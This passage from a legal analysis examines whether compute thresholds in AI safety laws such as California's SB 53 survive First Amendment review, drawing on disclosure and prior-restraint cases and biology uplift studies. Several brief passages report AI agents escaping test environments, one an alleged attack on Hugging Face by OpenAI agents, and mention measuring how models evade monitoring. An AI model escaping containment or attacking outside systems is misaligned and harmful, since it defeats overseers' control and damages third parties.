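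### Would the same thresholds have passed anyway?

The Legislature would probably have adopted SB 53's compute threshold even if it had been worried only about runaway models and autonomous attacks. It would still have wanted to know about the largest general-purpose models, and it would have had the same practical reasons to identify them by compute. Two of the three dangers in the law's central definition are largely content-neutral, and the Legislature kept the threshold after removing instruction from the cyberattack clause.

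The state's case is weaker than the federal government's was in TikTok, where the justices relied on the fact that no legislator appeared to have disputed the security risk from data collection. In California, the content-neutral danger drew the most ridicule. Senate Judiciary Committee staff recorded that the Chamber of Progress, an industry group, said SB 1047 made developers write "speculative fiction" about "machines run amok". A developer could argue that some members who doubted such stories voted for SB 53 because they found the danger of biological weapons more believable.

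The state Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to none before the July and September amendments, so that vote was not on the definition that became law.

Even if the threshold would have counted as content-neutral, the clause on expert help with weapons would not have, because it writes the concern about dangerous knowledge into the statutory text. Duties that depend on that clause could therefore face a stricter test than the threshold.

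SB 1047 would have been harder to defend. The Assembly staff's concern about loss of control suggests that the threshold might have passed without any mention of weapons. But the Legislature's findings mentioned only weapons, and a judge who accepted those findings could reasonably conclude that weapons were the main reason for the threshold. Because Newsom vetoed the bill, it now matters mostly as background to SB 53. A developer could use it to show what Wiener was worried about in 2024. The state could reply that the Legislature put different findings in SB 53, and that those are the ones that count.

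Biden could probably have justified the 10^26 threshold by the dangers of automated cyberattacks and loss of control alone. Those dangers could hardly justify the 10^23 threshold for biological data, because they don't explain why such data needs a special rule. But even the lower threshold was not necessarily based on a communicative harm, since a specialised model may be dangerous because of the sequences it designs rather than anything it teaches.

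The most likely answer for New York and Illinois is also yes, mainly because they adopted a threshold that another state already had. But Hochul's and Edly-Allen's general remarks about safety would not prove it. Each state would have to use its own committee work and debates to show that legislators cared about the neutral dangers.

### Courts and Congress

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether a compute threshold is content-based, and no developer appears to have challenged SB 53's threshold. One likely reason for the lack of challenges is that the law mostly requires what the largest companies were already doing. Anthropic supported SB 53 and told legislators that the bill would formalise practices many frontier developers already followed.

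In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws. The task force does not appear to have sued over the thresholds in California, New York or Illinois.

In July 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI challenged a different kind of AI law under the First Amendment: Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which adds realistic nudity to pictures of people. That law refers to what an image shows, so xAI could argue that it was content-based without relying on the state's reasons for passing it. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited about three months to sue, and did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win. xAI has appealed. A developer that hopes to stop New York's or Illinois's law before January could be refused for the same reason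 if it delays.

In November 2026, California sued OpenAI for unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in July hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. The attack cannot explain why legislators voted for SB 53 a year earlier, but it makes their concern about autonomous cyberattacks look much less speculative. If the legislature updated the threshold in 2027, it could cite the attack as a reason unrelated to what a model tells anyone.

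Congress could override the state laws. In June 2026 two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. It would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A bipartisan bill from July would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Its sponsors justified it by citing the attack on Hugging Face, in which the models did the damage themselves. Neither proposal appears to have become law by early December.

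## xAI v. Bonta: when the threshold triggers a duty to disclose

In xAI v. Bonta, now before the Ninth Circuit, Elon Musk's company is suing California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, over Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), which requires it to publish a summary of its training data. xAI argues that this requirement violates the First Amendment. AB 2013 has no compute threshold, but the case matters for SB 53, which also requires developers to publish information. A developer could challenge that requirement even if it had no good objection to the 10^26 compute threshold.

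### The trigger and the duty

A law's trigger determines who must obey it, and its duty is what they must do. Suppose a city passes two laws for restaurants with more than 100 seats. One requires them to post the calories in each dish, and the other requires them to post their opinion on whether eating meat is wrong. Both laws have the same neutral trigger, but a court would be much more suspicious of the second.

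A threshold of 10^26 operations could likewise trigger very different duties:

| Duty | What the developer must do | Speech question the duty adds |
|---|---|---|
| Publish safety information | Tell the public something | Can the state compel this statement? |
| Test the model | Run the model and record the results | Usually little, unless the developer must publish the results or a bad result blocks release |
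| Get a licence | Wait for an official's permission | Could officials block models whose answers they dislike? |
| Obey a ban | Not train the model | None beyond the threshold itself |

Under a ban, the developer's case would depend almost entirely on the threshold. A licensing requirement would also raise the problem of official discretion that troubled the judges in Bernstein.

A testing duty may add very little to the burden on speech. A car maker that has to crash-test its cars is not speaking to anyone, and neither is a developer that questions its own model and keeps the answers private. But if a bad result blocks the model's release, the state is restricting the model because of what it can explain.

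A law that imposes a duty to publish specifies what the developer must write about, so the developer can object without proving anything about why legislators chose 10^26.

### Three tests for compelled statements

Courts usually treat a law that requires someone to say something specific as content-based, because it dictates the content. Strict scrutiny is therefore the default, and a challenger doesn't need Reed's second step. The protection against compelled speech also covers facts, a point xAI stresses in a Supreme Court brief supporting drug companies, *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026). The brief quotes an earlier ruling that speakers may withhold even "statements of fact the speaker would rather avoid".

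Commercial speech, such as advertising, has less protection. In Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission (1980), the Supreme Court struck down New York's ban on advertising that encouraged people to use more electricity. It set out a form of intermediate scrutiny for restrictions on commercial speech. The government needs a substantial interest, and the law must directly advance it without being more extensive than necessary.

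The test from Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel (1985) is more lenient still. Ohio required lawyers who advertised "no win, no fee" services to say whether a losing client would have to pay court costs. The Court upheld the requirement because an advertiser has only a minimal interest in withholding facts that customers need to avoid being misled. Under this test, a state may require disclosure of "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial interest and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. Courts uphold most disclosure laws that they review under this test.

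To choose between these tests, a court must first decide whether the required statement is commercial speech and, if it is, whether Central Hudson or Zauderer applies. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes both choices as increasingly unsettled. Courts used to apply Zauderer almost routinely to factual disclosures by businesses, but that changed after National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra (NIFLA, 2018). California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice about free or low-cost state services that included abortion. The Supreme Court refused to apply Zauderer, partly because abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic".

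The Ninth Circuit went further in X Corp. v. Bonta (2024), which concerned a California law requiring social media companies to report how they moderated categories of posts chosen by the state, including hate speech, racism and misinformation. A trial judge had allowed the law under Zauderer, but the Ninth Circuit held that the reports were not commercial speech and applied strict scrutiny. It suggested that California could require a company to disclose its existing moderation policies, but could not require it to take positions on fraught political topics using the state's categories.

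Courts can block a disclosure law even when its topic isn't political. The Ninth Circuit also blocked a law that made online businesses report on the risk of children seeing harmful material, because they had to give opinions about what was harmful. In 2019 it upheld Berkeley's warning about radiation from mobile phones under Zauderer, even though people disagreed about the danger. But courts have since rejected cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate and about acrylamide, a chemical found in some foods, because scientists disagreed about the risk. Scientists also disagree about how much a chatbot would help someone make a biological weapon.

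### xAI's case against AB 2013

AB 2013 applies to developers of generative AI systems available to Californians, whatever the size of the model. They must publish a "high-level summary" of their training data that covers twelve topics. These include where the data came from, roughly how much there is, whether it contains copyrighted or personal information, and whether the developer used synthetic (computer-generated) data.

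xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It argued that the summary would reveal trade secrets, so that California was taking its property without paying, and that the law was too vague. It also made a First Amendment claim. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) calls the disclosure rule "content- and viewpoint-based" and says it fails strict scrutiny.

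One argument that the law is content-based relied on its exemptions for systems used only for security, flying aircraft or national defence. Sokhansanj considers this argument weak in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (2026), because exempting a system for its purpose does not obviously discriminate between messages. California could defend the limits of a compute threshold in the same way.

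xAI's other argument was about the state's reasons. A legislative analysis of the bill mentioned "data riddled with implicit and explicit biases", and xAI claimed that California was trying to influence its models' viewpoints by exposing what went into them.

On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. In his order, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* reprints at length, he noted that the phrase about bias came from the California Labor Federation, which supported the bill, and not from a legislator. Nothing in the statute suggested that the state wanted to change the models' answers. Bernal was deciding whether the law compelled commercial speech, not applying Reed's second step, but his treatment of the evidence is still relevant to a challenge to SB 53. A developer could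 cite SB 53's own definition of catastrophic risk, which is much better evidence than a trade union group's argument.

Bernal found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they would help people choose between models. Someone with medical questions, for example, might want to know whether a developer had used medical data. He was inclined to regard the information as factual and uncontroversial, but he applied Central Hudson rather than Zauderer because the Supreme Court had rarely used Zauderer outside cases about misleading advertising.

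xAI had not shown that it was likely to win under that test. Bernal thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. But he also thought later evidence might show that they were of limited use, or that the law demanded more than it needed to. He wrote that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning. This was an acknowledgement that the evidence was incomplete, and California should not treat the ruling as a final endorsement of AI disclosure laws.

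### The appeal

xAI appealed, calling Bernal's decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports. It wants strict scrutiny. California wants a more lenient test than Bernal used, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*.

In its Supreme Court brief, xAI argues that Central Hudson should apply only when a state restricts commercial speech, not when it forces a silent company to speak. Otherwise, it warns, states could make Hermès explain who gets to buy its most coveted handbags. The argument would subject a very wide range of disclosure laws to strict scrutiny, which is a good reason to doubt that the courts will accept all of it.

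Ninth Circuit precedent is also against xAI. In 2025 the court considered an Oregon law that made drug companies explain their prices. According to the court staff's summary, which the drug industry group PhRMA (2026) included with its Supreme Court petition, the judges classified this "product-specific economic information" as commercial speech. They did not choose between Central Hudson and Zauderer. A three-judge panel normally has to follow such a ruling, so xAI may need a larger panel or the Supreme Court to accept its broadest argument.

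The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. It had not published a decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), and none appears to have followed by early December. Transformer reports fears that a broad win for xAI could endanger SB 53 and the laws in New York and Illinois. Such a ruling would bind only courts in the western states, though judges elsewhere might find it persuasive.

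### A climate case with a revenue threshold

Nine days before the xAI argument, the Ninth Circuit decided Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez, which may be more important for SB 53. Business groups had challenged two California climate disclosure laws. One requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions. The other requires companies with more than $500 million to publish reports on the financial risks that climate change poses to them.

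A majority of the judges held that a company's emissions from its own operations and the energy it buys are facts that matter to investors. Reports on them are therefore commercial speech, and the duty to report them probably survives intermediate scrutiny. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes the majority's observation that no company has to "attribute culpability" or endorse the state's climate policies. The majority considered emissions by suppliers and customers too remote from a company's own business, so it applied strict scrutiny to the duty to report those, and that duty probably fails.

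The duty to publish climate risk reports also received strict scrutiny. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that companies would have had to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and judge how climate change should affect their plans. The majority considered these subjective judgements on a contested political issue rather than commercial facts.

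The $500 million threshold for these reports does not depend on any subject or opinion, and SB 53 uses the same figure for its heavier duties. That threshold did not make the required reports neutral, and one based on a count of operations would not either.

The ruling is preliminary, and WilmerHale expects further review. The judges suggested that California could regulate emissions directly instead of making companies write about climate risk. If the ruling stands, then by the same logic, requiring an AI developer to secure its model weights might raise less of a speech problem than requiring it to publish a discussion of the risk of theft.

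### Weapons risk above 10^26 operations

Suppose a state makes every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations publish how it assesses the risk of someone using the model to make a weapon. The likely test depends on what exactly the developer has to write:

| Required statement | Closest comparison | Likely test |
|---|---|---|
| Which tests the developer ran and what it found | A company's own emissions; AB 2013 | Central Hudson, or possibly Zauderer |
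| The safety policy the developer already follows | Existing moderation policies in X Corp. | Probably Central Hudson |
| How likely the model is to contribute to mass deaths | Climate risk reports | Probably strict scrutiny |

The state would argue that all three statements describe the developer's own product. But AB 2013's summaries help a customer decide which model to use, while weapons risk mostly concerns people other than the customer. Someone who wants help with a tax return gets the same help whether or not the model can explain how to grow a virus. The state could plausibly answer that investors and business customers care about a disaster that might ruin the developer. However, the Ninth Circuit rejected a similar argument about suppliers' emissions because the connection to investors' decisions was too weak.

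The developer would also object to using the state's categories, as X Corp. did. Its objection would be weaker than X Corp.'s, because hardly anyone defends helping terrorists make a pathogen, while people often argue about what counts as misinformation. A law that let developers explain their own methods and conclude that the risk was small would be easier to defend than one that made them print the state's warning.

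SB 53 requires covered developers to publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Such a plan seems to fall between a factual report and a prediction. Descriptions of tests and procedures should get intermediate scrutiny. If the state required a developer's opinion of how dangerous its model is, that requirement would be vulnerable after Sanchez.

### A suspect reason behind a mild duty

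Conversely, a court might decide that a threshold is content-based because legislators feared what people would learn from large models, but still review the disclosure duty leniently. For example, the law might only require developers above 10^26 operations to publish each model's release date and supported languages, which would give customers ordinary facts about a product.

Zauderer supports this result. Ohio regulated lawyers' advertisements because they might mislead readers, which is a communicative harm, and the Supreme Court still applied its most lenient test. Tests for commercial speech already account for the state's concern with content.

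That leniency has limits. In NIFLA, the Court also rejected a rule requiring pregnancy centres without a medical licence to give clients a simple notice saying so, partly because the rule covered an oddly narrow group of speakers. In Sorrell, Vermont's hostility to drug companies' message counted against its law even though the case concerned marketing. A state that made only the largest developers publish information because it disliked the political slant of their models' output could not expect a lenient test, even if the information was routine.

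The distinction also affects what a developer gains by winning. After Sanchez, a trial judge must decide whether the duty to report suppliers' and customers' emissions can be separated from the rest of the law. A court could similarly strike down a duty to predict weapons risk and leave a compute threshold in place for other duties. If the court struck down the threshold, none of the duties that depended on it would apply to anyone.

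## Would a compute threshold survive if it were held content-based?

Suppose a state bans companies from releasing any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP until a state agency approves it. The agency must refuse approval if the model poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Most legislators who spoke for the bill worried that a model could teach someone to make a biological weapon, and a few worried that a model could attack computer networks by itself.

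No state appears to have such a law, though California may be moving in that direction. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a November announcement from the Governor of California, recommends compulsory independent testing, a power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency, and a power to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors.

An approval rule burdens speech much more than SB 53 does, because the public cannot read a model's answers until the agency acts.

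### The ban under intermediate scrutiny

If a court classified the ban as content-neutral, the state could defend it as a way to prevent autonomous attacks. Protecting hospitals and power grids from them is an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech.

The state would also have to show that the danger is real and that the ban would reduce it. Courts give legislatures some leeway here. In 1997, the Supreme Court upheld the must-carry rules for cable television by five votes to four, after the case returned from the trial court with another 18 months of evidence. The justices asked whether Congress had drawn reasonable conclusions from substantial evidence, and they deferred to its predictions about what would happen to local stations without the law. A state legislature might get less deference than Congress, but it could still act before a harm such as a blackout occurred.

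It would also have evidence. In *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 report on implementing SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues note that models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and broken into outside databases. The Governor of California cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in other platforms.

The burden on speech would be harder to justify. Under McCullen, the state would have to show that measures burdening substantially less speech would fail. One such measure is an emergency shutdown power, which would let people use a model until something went wrong. The state could answer that nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded its weights. That is a good reason to review downloadable models before release, but a weaker reason to hold back a model that runs only on its developer's servers. The developer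 can switch that model off, although an attack might do a lot of damage first.

A court might therefore uphold the ban for downloadable models only. The state's chances would improve if the law set clear criteria for approval and gave the agency a short deadline.

### Brown and Williams-Yulee

If the court instead held that the ban was content-based, the state would have to meet the standard from Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association (2011). In that case, California had banned the sale and rental of violent video games to children. California cited psychological studies linking such games to aggression, though one of its own experts admitted that Bugs Bunny cartoons had about the same effect. The Supreme Court found that the studies showed correlation at best and that the effects were small.

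California argued that its legislature could make a prediction based on competing studies, as Congress had done with the must-carry rules. Justice Scalia replied that those rules were content-neutral. Under strict scrutiny, the state had to identify an actual problem and show that restricting speech was necessary to solve it. The state bore the risk of uncertainty, so "ambiguous proof will not suffice". He also called the law "wildly underinclusive" because it left children free to buy violent books and cartoons, which he thought raised doubts about whether the state was really pursuing the interest it claimed.

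States do sometimes win. In Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar (2015), the Court upheld a Florida rule that barred judicial candidates from personally asking for campaign money. Lanell Williams-Yulee, who had signed a fundraising letter and posted it online, pointed out that Florida still let candidates' committees ask for money and let the candidates write thank-you notes to donors. Chief Justice Roberts answered that a state may start with its most pressing concern without tackling every part of a problem at once. He also accepted that the interest behind the rule, public confidence in judges, was hard to prove with documents.

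A state defending a compute threshold would quote Roberts on under-inclusion to argue that a threshold that misses some dangerous models may still reduce the danger from the rest. But Florida's rule only barred candidates from personally asking for money, while an approval rule holds back everything a model could produce. Roberts's leniency about proof also fits this case poorly. Researchers can measure whether a model helps a beginner in a laboratory, so a court would probably expect the state to produce such measurements.

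Justice Thomas wrote in 2025 that the Court had only once held that a law triggered strict scrutiny under the First Amendment and survived it. In that case, Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project, the Court deferred to Congress and the executive on national security. He did not count Williams-Yulee, where only four of the five justices who upheld the rule thought that strict scrutiny applied. The D.C. Circuit assumed that strict scrutiny applied to the TikTok law and upheld it, but that was also a federal law about a foreign adversary.

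### Do models help beginners make weapons?

Preventing an epidemic is plainly a compelling interest. Under Brown, the dispute would be about whether large models make one more likely.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that modelled the work of producing a virus. Researchers randomly assigned half of them to use the internet without chatbots, while the other half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies' safety filters were off. Nobody taught the participants how to do the work, and the people who judged the results did not know who had used a model.

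Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 per cent) completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). The models seemed to help somewhat with individual steps. On one core task, 68.8 per cent of the people with models succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference that just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. When the researchers pooled all five tasks, they estimated that access to a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also tended to get further before they got stuck.

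A developer would quote the headline result, which would hurt the state under Brown. But only nine people finished the whole sequence, so the trial could not rule out a large effect on completion. It also tested models from mid-2025. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) found that the best models were improving each year by about as much as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If that trend has continued, models have since improved by more than that gap.

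On computer-based tasks, models already made a much bigger difference. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared beginners who had models with beginners who had only the internet on several sets of biology problems. After adjustment for differences between participants and problems, average accuracy was about 5 per cent with only the internet and over 17 per cent with models. The exception was a long written exercise in virology, where the two groups did about equally well. The beginners with models outscored experts on three of the four sets with expert scores.

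Together the two studies suggest that people learned a great deal from models in 2025 but that beginners lacked more than knowledge. People in the laboratory trial had to use their hands, choose the right materials and notice when something had gone wrong, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any model. The law requires the state to prove a risk of harm, and better answers to virology questions are only a step towards it. The state could reply that even a small increase in the chance of an epidemic is intolerable. A judge might well accept that argument for a modest duty, but Scalia's opinion makes it hard to accept for a ban on release.

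The record on cyberattacks is different, because some of the clearest evidence concerns attacks that models have already carried out themselves. That evidence would also help the state under strict scrutiny, because a court that applied that test on account of legislators' fears about pathogens would still have to consider every interest the state put forward. The state's content-neutral reason might therefore also be the one it can best prove.

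### A fixed number in a changing industry

Even if large models are dangerous, the state would have to show that a threshold of 10^26 operations is a good way to identify them. In 2024, supporters of that threshold meant it to apply to the next generation of models.

Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. The disclosure appeared in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a response to an OpenAI proposal for shared limits on AI development. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification on social media that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first. Those models would therefore fall below the threshold even under California's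 method of counting, which includes a developer's own fine-tuning. One reply to the post points out that the disclosure covers only "most" of the models, so Anthropic's largest ones may have used more.

Under the imaginary ban, Anthropic could have released most of its 2026 models without asking anyone. (SB 53 works differently, because a company that trains one model above the threshold becomes a frontier developer.)

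The main reason is that developers keep finding ways to get more out of each operation. Ho and colleagues put 179 models on a single scale of ability, using their scores on 38 tests, and estimated how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level was falling. Their answer was roughly sixfold a year. For a model that once took 10^26 operations, this means:

after one year: 10^26 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP

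after two years: 10^26 ÷ 36 ≈ 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP

At that rate, by 2026 a developer could have matched a model that only just crossed the threshold in 2024 using less than 3 per cent of the threshold compute. This estimate is rough because some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*. A developer who starts with far less compute may therefore not get the full sixfold gain.

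Developers can also improve a model after pre-training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Kaplan's figures for three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7), which were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general ability. Most of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a computer strengthens whatever worked. This practice also uses compute, so a threshold that counts all training would capture some of it. The example shows why counting only pre-training would work badly.

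A legislature could lower the threshold, but at a sixfold gain each year, a cut from 10^26 to 10^25 operations would offset only about 15 months of progress, and it would cover more companies. Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill in October 2026 that treated models above 10^25 operations as frontier models. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A court applying strict scrutiny would face the same dilemma, because a high threshold misses capable models and a low one covers start-ups whose models are no longer near the frontier.

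A test based on money rather than operations has the same problem, because better training methods reduce the cost of a given ability as well as the compute it takes. A Michigan bill, for example, would cover any developer that had spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*.

Efficiency gains help the state in one way, because the ban takes less away from readers if a company can release a nearly equivalent model just below the threshold. But the ban also protects people less, and a law that achieves little is hard to defend as necessary under strict scrutiny.

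### Narrower laws

Strict scrutiny also requires the state to choose the least restrictive measure that would work about as well. A developer could suggest several.

The state could test each model for the danger it wants to prevent. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes an assessment in which beginners simulate the main steps of a biological attack with and without a model, which lets the developer measure how much the model helps. A law could restrict only the models that fail such a test, instead of every model above a compute threshold. These tests are slow and expensive, but if the state can make every large developer wait for approval, it can presumably make them pay for testing.

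A law like that would be content-based on its face. But once a court has held the compute threshold content-based, the threshold's neutral wording no longer helps the state, and the threshold still fits the state's purpose less closely than the alternative.

The state could also act at a later step between knowledge and a weapon, for example by requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. This would regulate sales rather than speech, and it would also work against people who learned from a textbook. The state might answer that some sellers are abroad and that screening can fail, but it would still have to explain why it had not tried requiring it.

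According to Radar Digital, Kaplan proposes testing a finished model's abilities and measuring how well it can evade monitoring and how much it contributes to building its successors. Independent evaluators would have access inside the laboratories. Singer and colleagues favour SB 53's approach, in which companies disclose how they manage risks and the government checks those disclosures. A developer would cite both proposals as evidence that experts see workable options short of a ban on release.

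The approval rule would therefore probably fail strict scrutiny. The state's interest is strong enough, but its evidence about pathogens is mixed, its threshold misses many of the best models, and it has not tried milder measures. A law that required testing, and required approval only for models that gave substantial help with a weapon in those tests, would have a much better chance of surviving.

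### Why a Texas law on sexual content got a milder test

The Supreme Court recently showed that a law can name its subject and still avoid strict scrutiny. A Texas statute requires commercial websites to check that visitors are adults if more than a third of their content is "sexual material harmful to minors", as Sidley's *Texas Age Verification Law Upheld* explains. An official has to look at a site's content to know whether the law applies, so the law seems content-based under Reed's first step.

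A trial judge blocked a state age-verification law for websites partly because he thought there were "more effective and less restrictive" ways to protect children, according to Tech Policy Press' *Supreme Court Ruling Shifts Ground on Online Age Verification and Free Speech*. The Supreme Court upheld the law by six votes to three in Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton (2025), applying intermediate scrutiny, which made those alternatives much less important. In 2004, the Court had applied strict scrutiny to a similar federal law and found it probably unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025).

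Justice Thomas began with states' existing power to forbid anyone to give children material that is obscene for children, even if adults have a right to see it. He reasoned that this power includes ordinary means of enforcement, such as asking for proof of age. Adults have no right to see the material without showing that they are adults, so the law burdened their protected speech only incidentally.

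Justice Kagan, writing for the three dissenters, would have applied strict scrutiny. Ballotpedia's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* quotes her view that a state should not restrict adults' access to protected speech "if that is not in fact necessary". FIRE, a free-speech group, objects in *Supreme Court case upholding age-verification for online adult content* that the majority relied on a new idea of "partially protected speech".

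Thomas's reasoning would be harder to apply to a compute threshold, because Texas was enforcing a valid ban on giving certain material to certain people. A state could argue that reviewing large models is just a way to enforce a ban on helping terrorists make weapons. But no state has a ban comparable to Texas's on explaining virology to adults, and most such explanations are lawful whoever hears them. In United States v. Stevens (2010), the Court also refused to recognise new kinds of unprotected speech merely because their harms seemed to outweigh their value.

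The burdens also differ. An adult in Texas can see a film once he proves his age, but under an approval rule, nobody can use the model until the agency approves it, no matter what they can prove about themselves or what they want to ask.

Paxton would help a state more if the state required developers to check a user's identity and profession before their models gave expert help with dangerous pathogens. Scientists would still get their answers, and everyone else could use the models for other purposes. Even this law might get strict scrutiny, because the state would have no ban on telling adults about pathogens that the identity check could enforce, but it would be far easier to defend as narrow.

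### Asking permission to publish

An approval rule, unlike SB 53, also faces the objection that it is a prior restraint, meaning an order or licensing rule that stops speech before it happens rather than punishing the speaker afterwards. English printers once needed a licence for every book, and the First Amendment's protection of the press grew partly out of opposition to that system. The Supreme Court applies a "heavy presumption" against prior restraints. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, it refused to stop two newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government said publication would endanger national security.

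The presumption has exceptions. In Near v. Minnesota (1931), the Court suggested that the government could stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin went further and barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide but feared it could help a medium-sized country build a bomb faster. The government dropped the case during the appeal after a newspaper published similar information.

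A state would find that ruling attractive because it is one of the few in which a judge blocked publication of dangerous technical knowledge. But it was a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, who could read the article he was ruling on, whereas an agency reviewing a model has to judge billions of answers that nobody has asked for yet.

Whether a compute threshold survived would also depend on its procedures. In Freedman v. Maryland (1965), the Court struck down a state's system for approving films. It held that a censor must decide quickly and must go to court to keep a film off the screen, and that the court must rule promptly. In Thomas v. Chicago Park District (2002), the Court did not require all these safeguards for large-event permits in city parks, because officials did not consider what anyone planned to say. Officials still needed clear standards, and a refused applicant had to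 be able to go to court.

The agency's choice of what to examine determines which of these rules applies to the ban, even though the threshold of 10^26 operations determines which developers must seek approval. An agency that checked only whether a company could shut its model down and protect the weights from theft would resemble Chicago's parks department. If it asked the model about pathogens and refused approval because the answers were too good, it would look much more like Maryland's film censors.

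Anthropic's draft federal bill avoids much of this problem. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) adds that a judge in Washington, D.C., would decide. The government would therefore have to go to court, as in Freedman, and prove a danger close to the one in the troopship example.

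Safety advocates disliked the draft for much the same reasons. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft may make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today, and calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill. Anthropic has said it will revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The critics have a point about safety, since a government that has to prove imminent danger may act too late. But a revision that lets officials block models on weaker evidence would be easier to challenge.

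### Compute as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds could reply that much of this criticism misunderstands what a threshold is for. As a first filter, it only has to pick out models that deserve a closer look. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold fills in a form or runs a test and carries on. A second trigger based on test results could catch dangerous models that the threshold misses.

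This defence is persuasive for light duties. It is stronger if the state reviews the compute threshold every year, so that the law keeps applying to developers "themselves at the frontier" (California Department of Technology, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*).

The defence weakens as the duty gets heavier. Under an approval rule, a harmless model that crosses the threshold stays off the market until the agency finishes its review. The state could reduce the damage by approving models automatically after 30 days unless it found a specific danger. The threshold would then determine little more than who had to notify the agency, and a court would look mainly at the grounds on which the agency could object.

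### Which danger does compute measure?

Compute also fits some reasons for regulating better than others, and it is a poor guide to how much weapons knowledge a model contains. A developer can replace papers about dangerous viruses in the training text with other material and use exactly as many operations. Small biology models may contain more information about viruses than much larger general models.

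General ability is harder to remove. A model that can plan a long project, write software and recover from its mistakes can use those skills to run a business or to break into a company's computers. Ho and colleagues found that a single number for each model's ability predicted its scores on many tests fairly well, though some Claude models did better than predicted at coding and worse on a test that involved images. At any given time, models trained with more compute tend to be better at most things. So a legislature that wants to watch the most capable models because they might act in ways nobody can control has a fairly good reason to start with those trained with the most compute.

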